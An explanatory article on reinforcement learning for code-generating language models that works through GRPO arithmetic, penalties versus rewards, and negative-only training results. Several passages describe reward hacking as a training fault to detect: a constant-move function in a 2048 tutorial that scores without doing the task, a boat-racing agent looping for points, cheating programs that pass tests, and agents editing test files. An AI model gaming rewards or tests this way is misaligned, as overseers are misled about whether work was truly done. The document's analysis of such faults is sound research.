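# Penalties versus positive rewards in reinforcement learning for code generation

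## How is a model trained to write code, and what do penalties and hints do?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a numerical score, and an optimiser adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers of language models apply it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and imitate worked answers. The method suits programming because a computer can run a program and check what it does.

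The designers choose the scoring rule. They can reward the model for programs that work, give it smaller rewards for signs of progress, or penalize it by subtracting points when a program shows a fault they specified in advance, such as a trick that collects points without doing the task. The arithmetic the training algorithm applies to these scores partly determines when penalties shape the finished model more than rewards do.

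### From prompt to update

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the older terms of reinforcement learning to language models. The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over what it may write. When the answer is a program, this is a distribution over programs. Each token (a word or a fragment of one) is an action, and an episode runs from the first token to the end of the answer. A rollout is one sampled attempt, from prompt to finished program, and the reward usually comes once, at the end.

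To begin a training step, the trainer gives the model the same task several times, often eight or sixteen, and random sampling makes the resulting programs differ. Each program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage, and a checker turns the result into a reward. The optimiser then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the better programs in the group more likely and the worse ones less likely. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains the repetition as a measurement of the model's uncertainty. A task is useful only when some attempts succeed and others fail, because otherwise there are no better programs to favour over worse ones.

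Training a coding agent, which works on an existing codebase over many turns, follows the same pattern with more steps. *Sandman* (2026) describes a production system in which the agent receives a report of a software issue and a copy of the repository, then runs commands and edits files. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts its changes as a patch and applies them in a separate grading sandbox, where tests determine the reward.

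### The group-relative advantage

The algorithm behind much of this training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. GRPO does not use rewards directly. It converts each one into an advantage, a measure of how the rollout compares with the other attempts at the same task:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / spread

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and spread are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The optimiser multiplies each advantage by the change in weights that would make that rollout more probable. A positive advantage therefore raises the rollout's probability and a negative one lowers it.

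Suppose that two of eight programs pass their tests, and that the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each passing program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing program gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The two positive advantages add up to 3.46 and the six negative ones to −3.46, so the total is zero. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that, for pass-or-fail rewards, if a share p of the programs passes, the advantage is √((1−p)/p) for a pass and −√(p/(1−p)) for a failure. If only one of eight programs passes, its advantage is +2.65, but if seven pass, each gets only +0.38.

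The failing programs in this example have a reward of zero, but training still makes them less likely because two others had higher rewards. If all eight had failed, every reward would equal the mean and the update would be zero.

Some trainers don't divide by the spread. *ExecCritic* (2026), which trains one agent to write tests and another to repair code, used eight attempts per issue for its test-writing agent and subtracted only the group mean. Under that rule, each of the eight programs above would get either +0.75 or −0.25. The difference matters once the reward includes penalties of different sizes.

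### What a reward can contain

An outcome reward is based on the final result. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) defines the usual version for code as 1 if the program passes every test for the problem and 0 otherwise. The paper also studies a reward equal to the share of tests passed, so a program that passes seven out of ten tests gets 0.7. This second reward is a dense hint, meaning a positive reward for a sign of progress short of success.

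Hints can also rank failures. *RLPF* (2026), a method for training models to write fast programs, assigns −0.05 to an answer with no program in it, 0 to a program that does not compile, +0.05 to one that crashes and +0.10 to one that runs but prints the wrong output. The −0.05 serves as the lowest rank rather than as a punishment. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends basing the reward on execution wherever tests exist and using other signals only to give feedback between successes.

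A behaviour penalty is an amount that the trainer subtracts from the reward when it detects a specified bad behaviour, regardless of the test results. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, penalise an agent's individual actions, using a fixed rule that checks each action and subtracts a set amount if, for instance, the agent issues a destructive command. These penalties target faults that do not affect whether the task succeeds, which a reward based only on the outcome cannot capture. Unlike a penalty in training, a "do not" instruction in the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, found that models followed ordinary coding constraints in the prompt over 99% of the time but often broke those that conflicted with their usual coding patterns.

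A hard check is a rule that marks a program as failed, or drops it from training, when it uses a forbidden shortcut. A program marked as failed stays in its group, and the update lowers its probability whenever another program in the group passes. A dropped program gets no reward, but the update does not lower its probability. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) leaves dropped programs out of the group average so that they do not distort the scores of the rest.

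### Lazy and greedy programs in the game 2048

The shortcuts are easy to see in the tile game 2048. The board is a grid of numbered tiles. Each move slides all the tiles in one direction, merges any two equal tiles that collide into one of double the value, and adds a new small tile. The player wins by building a tile worth 2048. In its *Tutorial*, Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, turns the game into a coding task. The model writes a short Python function that takes the board and returns a move, and the trainer uses that function to play a game.

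A lazy shortcut is a program that collects reward while doing almost none of the intended work. The tutorial contains one, a function whose only line returns the same letter every turn, which it uses to check that the game code runs. The tutorial gives 1 point for a function that compiles, 1 for avoiding forbidden imports, 2 for a game that runs without reaching 2048, and 20 for a win. The one-line function can collect 4 points without using the board, or 1 point if the board jams and the game runs into the time limit. A reply with no usable function gets −5. For a model whose early attempts are mostly broken, the one-line function is a large improvement. The prompt also shows a function with one fixed letter as its example of the format.

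A greedy shortcut is a program that takes the best immediate gain and so misses the better overall solution. In 2048, it would try all four moves on a copy of the board and return the direction with the largest merge total. This works reasonably well for a while, but strong play often requires skipping a merge to keep the largest tiles together in a corner. A program that looks only one move ahead scatters those tiles until the board fills up.

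Hugging Face's *RL Training with OpenEnv*, a tutorial on the same game, gives a reward of 1 for a win and otherwise a hint that grows with the logarithm of the highest tile, up to 0.9. A game that ends with a 512 tile gets 0.82. A greedy program that got this far could gain little more, and it could easily be a local optimum, meaning a strategy that no small change improves although a better one exists. A new rule for breaking ties would barely change its score, while a planning strategy needs several new parts that raise the score only when combined.

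Reward hacking is when a policy scores high on the reward as written without doing what its designers wanted. Yang and colleagues cite the classic case of a boat-racing game in which the agent circled a small area, repeatedly collecting the same items, and never finished the race. The constant function is another example. The greedy function is harder to police because it could be an honest but poor attempt at a solution. A trainer can expose the constant function by calling it on a hundred different boards and checking whether its answer ever changes. No similar test isolates the greedy function, because a good program also takes the largest merge much of the time.

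### Why the sign cancels

Designers with a working detector for the constant function could subtract 1 from the reward of every lazy program or add 1 to the reward of every other program. If three programs in a group of eight are lazy, and other rewards are ignored, the penalty gives rewards of −1 three times and 0 five times, with a mean of −0.375. The bonus gives rewards of 0 three times and 1 five times, with a mean of 0.625. In both cases, each lazy program's reward is 0.625 below the mean and every other program's is 0.375 above it. The standard deviation is 0.484 either way, so the advantages are −1.29 and +0.77, and the model receives the same update.

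Adding any constant c to every reward in a group also raises the mean by c, so each reward's difference from the mean is unchanged, because (r_i + c) − (mean + c) = r_i − mean. The spread depends only on these differences, so it doesn't change either. If L is the detector's verdict, 1 for a lazy program and 0 for any other, then the penalty is −L and the bonus is 1 − L. Replacing the penalty with the bonus therefore adds exactly 1 to every reward in the group, regardless of what the tests add.

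GRPO's division by the spread removes the scale of the rewards too. *Shop-R1* (2025), which trains models to imitate online shoppers, proves this and gives the example of a group with one success and three failures. Whether a failure's reward is 0 or −1, the advantages are the same, +1.73 for the success and about −0.58 for each failure. Without the division, adding a constant to every reward still has no effect, but doubling every reward doubles the update.

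The sign of the advantage still matters, because the equivalence applies only to the rewards that go into the formula. Negative-only training, which keeps only the negative advantages, pushes down wrong answers without pushing up right ones, and it changes a model differently from training that keeps both signs.

### Detection, frequency and size

If the sign does not separate a penalty from a reward, other properties must, including what the signal detects. Turning a laziness penalty into the equivalent reward would mean rewarding every program that is not lazy, including those that crash on the first move. Designers who speak of positive rewards usually mean rewarding an achievement, such as reaching a 512 tile or passing another test, which sorts the programs differently. A penalty on constant functions gives the greedy program and the planning program the same score, so it can remove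 the lazy strategy without favouring the better of the other two.

How often the policy produces the behaviour matters as much. A signal has no effect in a group where all the programs receive it or none do. By Bay and Yearick's formula for such groups, if the policy writes lazy functions 40% of the time, about 98% of groups of eight contain both lazy and other programs, so the penalty acts in nearly every group. If the policy writes a planning strategy once in a thousand attempts, a bonus for planning acts in 0.8% of groups. Training can change only reachable behaviour, meaning behaviour that the current policy samples often enough. Li and Shi argue that bad moves are usually common early in training, while verified progress on hard tasks is rare. Where that holds, a penalty will shape the model sooner than a hint of equal size, but the hint will act sooner when progress is common and the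 bad behaviour is rare.

A reward's size matters only relative to the other rewards in its group. Suppose again that two of eight programs pass, but that one of the two cheated. The table applies the GRPO formula to several ways of handling the cheating program.

| Treatment of the cheating program | Honest pass | Cheating pass | Each of the six failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
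| Hard check, dropped from the group | +2.45 | no update | −0.41 |
| Hard check, marked as failed | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Penalty of 2 | +2.00 | −2.00 | 0.00 |
| Penalty of 20 | +0.51 | −2.64 | +0.35 |

A penalty of 1 would cancel the reward for passing, which has the same effect as the hard check that marks the program as failed. A penalty of 20 widens the spread of rewards so much that the honest solution and the six failures get similar, positive advantages, so the update makes the failing programs more likely. Every treatment except the first removes the cheat's reward, but they have quite different effects on the other programs in the group.

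Very small penalties can also have large effects. *ViRA* (2026) considers a group in which every rollout is correct and one of them receives a tiny penalty. Because the rewards don't otherwise vary, dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the penalty, however small it is. In a group of twelve, the penalized rollout gets an advantage of −3.32, while a wrong answer gets only −1 when half the group is right.

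With only two rollouts, the size of the reward difference has almost no effect, because the better rollout gets +1 and the worse one −1 whenever their rewards differ at all. Unsloth's example configuration samples two programs per prompt and subtracts 20 for a forbidden import, described in its code comments as a heavy penalty. Under the formula above, that amount can decide which program ranks lower, but it cannot make the resulting update any stronger.

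### Two cases in which the sign matters

The cancellation depends on subtracting the group mean, which serves as a baseline. Older policy-gradient methods can run without a baseline and multiply each rollout's update by its raw reward. In the group with three lazy programs, a bonus of 1 then pushes up only the five others, while a penalty of 1 pushes down only the three lazy ones. The two updates are equal on average, because the rewards differ by a constant, which adds nothing to the expected gradient. But each training step uses only a few programs, so the updates can differ a great deal. For example, if all eight programs are lazy, the penalty lowers the probability of each, while the bonus has no effect.

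The sign of a reward also matters when rewards add up over steps and the model controls the number of steps. For example, a coding agent might receive 1 for fixing a bug and lose 0.1 for each command it runs. If the fix takes twenty commands, the agent's total is −1, whereas stopping immediately gives 0. If the agent instead receives 0.1 for each command, the same fix gives 3, but running fifty commands without fixing anything gives 5. Changing −0.1 to +0.1 adds 0.2 per command, so longer rollouts gain more, and subtracting the mean does not remove that difference.

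*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, isolates the effect in an environment with three states, where the agent can either continue until time runs out or end the episode early. Algorithms biased towards stopping do well when every step has a reward of −1 and badly when every step has a reward of +1. A penalty per step gives language models the same incentive, and according to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it can lead a model to break off its answer before it has solved the problem. In Li and Shi's experiments with agents, task success fell to zero in every run with a penalty and no outcome reward. They call this the inaction trap, a local optimum in which the policy avoids penalties by doing nothing useful.

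## Why does punishing wrong answers change a model differently from rewarding right ones?

GRPO's update combines positive and negative advantages, and researchers can train on either part alone. Positive-only training raises the probability of right answers, while negative-only training lowers the probability of wrong ones. The resulting models differ because a language model has a fixed amount of probability to divide among possible next tokens.

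### What one update does to the next token

At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Raising one token's score therefore takes probability from all the others. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) derived how right and wrong answers change these scores in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. In their analysis, every token of a right answer gets a reward of +1 and every token of a wrong answer gets −1. The optimiser then increases the reward multiplied by the probability of the sampled token.

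Let p_y be the probability of the sampled token y, and p_v the probability of any other token v. Raising y's own score increases p_y at the rate p_y(1 − p_y), while raising v's score decreases p_y at the rate p_y·p_v. These two rates give the direction of the update:

After a right answer, y's score changes by +p_y(1 − p_y) and every other score by −p_y·p_v.

After a wrong answer, y's score changes by −p_y(1 − p_y) and every other score by +p_y·p_v.

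Suppose the model is writing a function for 2048 and four tokens could come next, each committing the program to a different strategy. The table shows one update after a lazy program that counts as wrong, and a separate update after a greedy program that counts as right. The step size is 1, much larger than in real training.

| Strategy | Probability before | Score change, lazy punished | Probability after | Score change, greedy rewarded | Probability after |
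|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy (one fixed move) | 50.0% | −0.250 | 41.0% | −0.150 | 43.3% |
| Greedy (largest merge) | 30.0% | +0.150 | 36.7% | +0.210 | 37.3% |
| Planning | 15.0% | +0.075 | 17.0% | −0.045 | 14.4% |
| Nonsense | 5.0% | +0.025 | 5.4% | −0.015 | 5.0% |

Punishing the lazy program and rewarding the greedy one both raise the greedy strategy's probability by about seven points. Planning gains two points from the punishment but loses about half a point from the reward, because a reward takes probability from every alternative, good or bad. Punishment spreads the lost probability among the alternatives according to how likely each already was, so the greedy strategy gains over three times as much as planning, and even nonsense gains a little.

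Rewarding the lazy token instead of punishing it would only flip the sign of every score change in that column. The lasting difference comes from repetition. A rewarded token becomes more likely, so the model samples it more often and later updates reward it again, until it has nearly all the probability. A punished token becomes less likely, so the model samples it less often and later updates tend to have fewer chances to punish it. The factor 1 − p_y also keeps the punishment small for tokens whose probability is already near 1, such as the colon after a Python function's name and arguments. At a probability of 0.99, punishment lowers the score by only 0.0099, compared with 0.25 at a probability of 0.5.

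GRPO and its predecessor PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) divide the token's probability by its pre-update value. This removes the factor p_y from the formulas, so a rare token gets a larger update when the model samples it. The direction of each update and the split among the alternatives stay the same.

Designers who only want more variety can add an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability more evenly. Zhu and colleagues show that this bonus lowers the scores of likely tokens and raises those of unlikely ones, whether or not the tokens make sense. In the example, it would raise the nonsense token's score by 0.093 and the greedy token's by only 0.019. Punishing the lazy token raises the nonsense token's score by 0.025 and the greedy token's by 0.150.

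### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics, on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, with eight attempts per problem. They compared PPO, GRPO, positive-only training and negative-only training. The last two used the raw rewards of +1 or −1, because subtracting the mean from identical rewards would leave zero.

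They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If c of n attempts at a problem are right, the estimate for that problem is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A problem with one right answer in 256 attempts scores 0.4% at Pass@1 and 100% at Pass@256. Pass@1 therefore shows how reliable the model is, and Pass@256 shows roughly how many problems it can solve at all. The table gives results on the MATH test problems and on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2025 and AMC23.

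| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME, Pass@1 | AIME, Pass@256 | AMC, Pass@1 | AMC, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
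| Weighted mixture | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Negative-only training, which never reinforces right answers, raised Pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, nearly as much as GRPO's 13.1. Its Pass@256 was the same as the untrained model's. The trained model needed fewer attempts but did not solve more problems within 256, as one would expect if punishment mostly moved probability towards answers the model was already fairly likely to give. Positive-only training also raised Pass@1, but it did worse on MATH than the untrained model when allowed four or more attempts.

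The AIME results are weaker evidence because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and the gap between negative-only training and GRPO at Pass@256 is one problem.

Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, followed the same pattern. It stayed close to the untrained model's level under negative-only training and fell quickly under positive-only training, with PPO and GRPO in between. In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its step-by-step "thinking" mode off. Negative-only training raised its Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% the model reached with thinking on. GRPO reached 93.9%, but positive-only training didn't improve the score.

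Negative-only training began to make the model worse after hundreds of updates, so the paper doesn't recommend dropping rewards altogether. Its weighted mixture keeps the full punishment for wrong answers and multiplies the reward for right ones by 0.1. This mixture matched the best Pass@1 on MATH, stayed within 0.2 points of the best Pass@256, and did not show the same decline.

### Training on right answers alone

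If punishment matters this much, training without it should produce a worse model. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* by removing parts of GRPO. They trained three small models on 1,800 school mathematics problems. In one version they set every negative advantage to zero, so the model learned only from above-average answers.

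When trained only on above-average answers, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, fell from an average of 19.8% to 17.0% on five English-language mathematics benchmarks, whereas ordinary GRPO raised it to 25.6%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 32.8% to 35.7% with above-average answers alone and to 37.3% with GRPO. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the two methods differed by only 0.3 points. Training only on above-average answers seems to limit learning, but only the smallest model showed a large effect.

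Another of their versions used the raw reward without subtracting the group mean. The rewards in this experiment were never negative (1 for a right answer and 0.1 for the right format), so this version never pushed an answer's probability down either. With it, the smallest model scored 22.6% and the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 30.9%, which is lower than the larger model's score before training.

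Carrino and colleagues also tried removing GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability. The resulting method, RGRA (REINFORCE with Group Relative Advantage), keeps both positive and negative group-relative advantages. It averaged 26.5% and 38.3% on the two Qwen models, slightly better than GRPO. In these runs, the negative advantages mattered more than the clipping.

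### How much depends on the starting model

Negative-only training can only redistribute probability according to how likely the model already makes each alternative, so it needs a model whose second and third most likely answers are good. Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics, and they list this as a limitation.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models, again in mathematics. To train on both right and wrong answers, they used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on only right or only wrong answers improved the training reward, though less than training on both, and negative-only training kept Pass@32 close to DAPO's. This result did not hold for the other two models. With Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model without further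 training, the reward under negative-only training fluctuated without lasting progress, and the model eventually produced garbled text. The penalties had kept moving probability away from likely tokens, and some of it went to irrelevant ones. The nonsense row in the table above shows the same effect on a small scale.

Positive-only training failed differently on that model, whose answers became shorter until it guessed the result without working it out. On the third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, positive-only and negative-only training each damaged performance. This model had already learned from the worked answers of a much stronger one, so a strong starting point may be necessary but isn't sufficient. Training length could explain part of the disagreement, since Tang and colleagues ran 300 training steps, each with several updates, and Zhu and colleagues had seen a decline after hundreds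 of updates.

The two groups agree more than this suggests. Tang and colleagues measured how many short word sequences in each answer had already appeared in earlier correct answers, and how many were new. Positive-only training reused the most sequences, and negative-only training produced the most new ones. When they varied the weights on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they got the best result by giving right answers half the weight of wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues also favoured punishment, but more strongly, with a relative weight of 0.1 for right answers. Tang and colleagues also found that heavier punishment widened the gap between the probabilities computed by the software that generates answers and those computed by the software that trains the model, which can destabilise training.

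None of these experiments used a behaviour penalty. They punished every wrong answer, including an empty one, so the model couldn't avoid the penalty by doing nothing. A penalty for constant functions in 2048 covers much less. The same formulas apply to it, and in the example most of the probability that constant functions lose goes to the greedy strategy. But a penalty on wrong answers would also punish greedy programs whenever they failed to reach 2048, whereas the penalty for constant functions would stop having any effect once those functions disappeared. The results therefore support the idea that penalizing bad attempts can teach a lot, but they don't show that penalizing one specific fault teaches as much.

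The analysis also assumes that every answer is either right or wrong. With partial credit, a failed program can score above its group's mean, and the update then makes that program more likely.

### When a wrong answer is nearly right

A wrong answer usually contains a lot that is right, so punishing all its tokens equally can hold back correct answers that share them. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, call this "lazy likelihood displacement", where the probability of a correct answer rises very little during training or even falls.

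One experiment measured the effect on one mathematics problem at a time. The model produced eight answers and received a single GRPO update, and the change in the probability of the correct answers was recorded. The model was then reset before the next problem. For many problems the change was small, and for some it was negative. When the test was repeated without the negative advantages, many of these correct answers gained several times as much probability. The smallest gains came on problems where the wrong answers were almost right. For example, one problem asks how many odd numbers there are among the primes below 30. A wrong answer follows the same steps as a correct one and lists the primes properly, but leaves out 29 at the last step and gives eight instead of nine. The penalty applies to the whole answer, including the correct list of primes.

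Deng and colleagues address this with NTHR (negative token hidden reward), a method that reduces the penalty on selected tokens in wrong answers. For each of these answers' tokens, it compares the model's internal state and prediction error with those at every token of the correct answers in the group, then sums the results. A high total means that punishing the token would hold down the probability of the correct answers. The method reduces the penalty on tokens whose total exceeds a threshold, which it sets based on how strongly the correct answers support one another. Removing the penalty from the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped much less.

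With this change, the average over five mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.8 to 2.4 points in all five comparisons with GRPO. The models had 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The largest gain, from 33.9% to 36.3% on a 3-billion-parameter model, depends on just five more correct answers on AMC, a set of 40 problems, and the model's scores on two of the larger benchmarks fell. Removing negative advantages altogether lowered the average on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 1.3 points compared with GRPO.

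Code should be prone to the same problem, because a program that fails on one boundary case may share nearly every line with one that passes. Programs can also fail because the tests are wrong. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 2,365 groups of attempts that had contributed to GRPO updates for a coding agent. In 19.5% of the groups, or 12.2% on a stricter count, the task's tests had flaws that could reject correct solutions, so training may have made some correct programs less likely. Incorrect programs can also be rewarded. Even in runs on a cleaned version of the data, 87 of 300 randomly chosen patches that passed their tests were incorrect.

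### Which wrong answers teach most

Although near misses can do damage, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* that obviously wrong answers teach a model less. They trained a separate model to write plausible negative samples, meaning mathematical answers with tidy, convincing reasoning and a wrong result. They then used these as the rejected answers in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. This improved three models that had already been through reinforcement learning.

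| Model | After reinforcement learning | With ordinary wrong answers | With plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

The figures are averages over seven benchmarks. Di and colleagues got ordinary wrong answers by sampling and keeping the failures, and these made all three models worse. Plausible wrong answers made all three slightly better, but by no more than 0.55 points, so the harm from ordinary wrong answers is clearer than the benefit from plausible ones. The ordinary ones mostly contained obvious logical errors, while the plausible ones more often applied a wrong fact or theorem in an otherwise coherent argument. Di and colleagues also cite Hamdan and Yuret, who had earlier found that near misses gave a much stronger learning signal than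 random wrong answers.

This fits with lazy likelihood displacement if most of what a model can learn from a near miss lies in the few tokens that differ from a correct answer. DPO pairs each wrong answer with a right one, so the updates from the parts they share partly cancel out. A uniform penalty in GRPO also applies to the shared parts, unless a method like Deng and colleagues' protects them.

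### Tests on code

The closest test of negative-only training on programs comes from Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on programming problems without tests with known answers. Instead, the model wrote about ten extra inputs for each problem, and the trainer ran 16 candidate programs on them. A program's score was the share of inputs on which its output matched the most common one.

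Low agreement predicts failure much more reliably than high agreement predicts success. Over 91% of the programs that scored 0.5 or less failed the hidden tests. But among programs with a perfect score, 44% of the smaller model's and 52% of the larger model's also failed, often because many programs shared the same bug. Rewarding agreement would therefore reinforce many wrong programs, while punishing disagreement would usually penalize programs that are wrong.

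Xu and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO on these scores with a negative-only version that punished programs scoring below 0.5. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on two sets of competition problems, with Xu and colleagues' own method in the last row.

| Training | LiveCodeBench, Pass@1 | LiveCodeBench, Pass@256 | CodeContests, Pass@1 | CodeContests, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 40.1 | 25.0 | 50.3 |
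| GRPO on agreement | 27.3 | 31.9 | 27.1 | 40.7 |
| Negative-only | 25.0 | 47.9 | 27.3 | 64.1 |
| Lower half only, with entropy ceiling | 36.2 | 51.9 | 41.5 | 65.9 |

As in mathematics, negative-only training preserved variety, and in code it also increased the number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts. But the large improvement in Pass@1 did not carry over. On BigCodeBench and DS-1000, two further benchmarks of more practical programming, Pass@1 fell by more than five points while Pass@16 rose. Training was also unstable. On Qwen3-8B, entropy grew out of control after about 50 steps and performance collapsed.

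The paper's own method still relies almost entirely on penalties. It ranks the programs in each group and trains only on the worse half, most of which have negative advantages. It also adds a penalty when the model's entropy rises above a fixed ceiling. Adding that ceiling raised Pass@1 on LiveCodeBench by ten points. On that benchmark, the method even beat GRPO's 32.4% at Pass@1 and 36.6% at Pass@256, although GRPO had access to the problems' public tests. Punishing bad programs can thus teach a model to write good ones, provided that something stops the probability removed from the bad ones from spreading too widely.

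A related problem has occurred in training for code repair. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on training a general-purpose language model, says that prompts on which none of 16 attempts scored above 0.5 made training less stable and less effective, so the training procedure skips the update for those prompts.

Tang and colleagues also trained models on mathematics with the weighted mixture and tested them on LiveCodeBench. The mixture beat GRPO on all three models, with 13.8% against 11.6%, 30.4% against 29.4% and 44.6% against 42.5%. Extra weight on wrong answers in mathematics therefore didn't harm coding, but the training never penalized a bad program. Xu and colleagues did penalize programs, but for disagreeing with other programs, so their experiments don't show how negative-only training would perform with a reliable test suite.

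## Which signals still teach when every program fails?

GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same task. If every program in a group fails its tests, a pass-or-fail reward gives them all 0, and the update is zero even if some programs are much closer to working than others. This happens most on hard problems, where the model has the most to learn. A penalty or a hint can restore the update, but only if the programs then receive different scores.

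### How often a group gives no update

When every program in a group fails, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the group gives no update. He, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this advantage collapse in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*. A group in which every program passes gives no update for the same reason. In both cases the spread of the rewards is also zero, so trainers add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

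Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, give a formula for how often all the rewards in a group are equal. If each of G attempts passes independently with probability q, the chance is q^G + (1 − q)^G. For groups of eight, that is 43% when q is 10%, 66% when q is 5%, and 92% when q is 1%.

In *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report on training a model to write programs for optimisation solvers, the starting model failed all eight attempts at 50 of the 93 problems in a hard benchmark. In mathematics, He and colleagues found collapse rates of 28% to 45% for models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Across 245 training set-ups, the collapse rate early in training accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. The set-ups differed in model size and problem difficulty, which affect both collapse rate and accuracy, so the correlation doesn't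 prove that collapsed groups caused the poor results.

DAPO, the variant of GRPO that Tang, Zhan and colleagues used, discards groups with equal rewards and samples more attempts to replace them. This avoids empty updates, but the model still learns nothing from the problems it always fails.

### What an added signal must supply

Li and Shi use the variance of the rewards, which is the square of their spread, to work out when another signal can help. Let the total reward be R = O + bP, where O is the outcome reward, P is the added signal (a penalty or a hint) and b is its weight. With a bar for the group mean, each reward's distance from the mean is

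R − R̄ = (O − Ō) + b(P − P̄)

Squaring both sides gives

(R − R̄)² = (O − Ō)² + b²(P − P̄)² + 2b(O − Ō)(P − P̄)

and averaging over the group gives

Var(R) = Var(O) + b²·Var(P) + 2b·Cov(O, P)

The covariance, Cov(O, P), is positive if successful attempts tend to have higher values of P and negative if they tend to have lower ones. When every program fails, O is the same for all of them, so Var(O) and Cov(O, P) are both zero. Only b²·Var(P) remains, so all the variation must come from the added signal, P.

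When every program in a group fails, the size of the penalty has no effect under GRPO as long as it isn't zero, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the penalty's size, b. Suppose none of eight programs for 2048 wins, and three of them are constant functions that each lose 0.5. Then P is −1 for those three and 0 for the other five, Var(P) is 0.234, b is 0.5 and Var(R) is 0.059. The advantages are −1.29 for the constant functions and +0.77 for the rest, the same as with the earlier penalty of 1 on three lazy programs.

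The covariance term matters when some programs pass. If two of the eight pass, both by cheating, and the penalty for cheating is 1, then Var(O) and b²·Var(P) are both 0.1875, while 2b·Cov(O, P) is −0.375. The total is zero because all eight programs have a reward of 0. The penalty therefore stops the update from favouring the cheats but doesn't make them less likely.

Even when the variance is above zero, the update may not lead towards a correct program. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* tested this on 392 programming tasks for which all 16 sampled programs had failed. It applied one small update, with the share of tests passed as the reward, and measured whether a known correct program became more likely. In most cases its probability barely changed. In 57.4% of the tasks, the rewards reinforced at least one program with an unsuitable approach and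 discouraged another that needed only a small repair.

### Why bad moves may be easier to score than progress

Li and Shi argue for penalties partly because a computer can check for bad actions more easily than for progress. A fixed rule can recognise a destructive command or an edit to a test file from that single action. Judging whether an edit has brought the agent closer to fixing a bug is much harder, because the checker would need to know a good deal about the solution. They also argue that, early in training, some attempts in a group will make a given bad move and others won't, so a penalty gives them different scores. Few attempts at a hard task get partway to success, so a reward for partial progress often gives every attempt the same score of zero.

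The argument depends on how often each behaviour occurs and how easily a rule can detect it, not on whether the signal is negative. A positive reward for something only some attempts do, such as running the tests before submitting, could distinguish between failed attempts as well as a penalty could.

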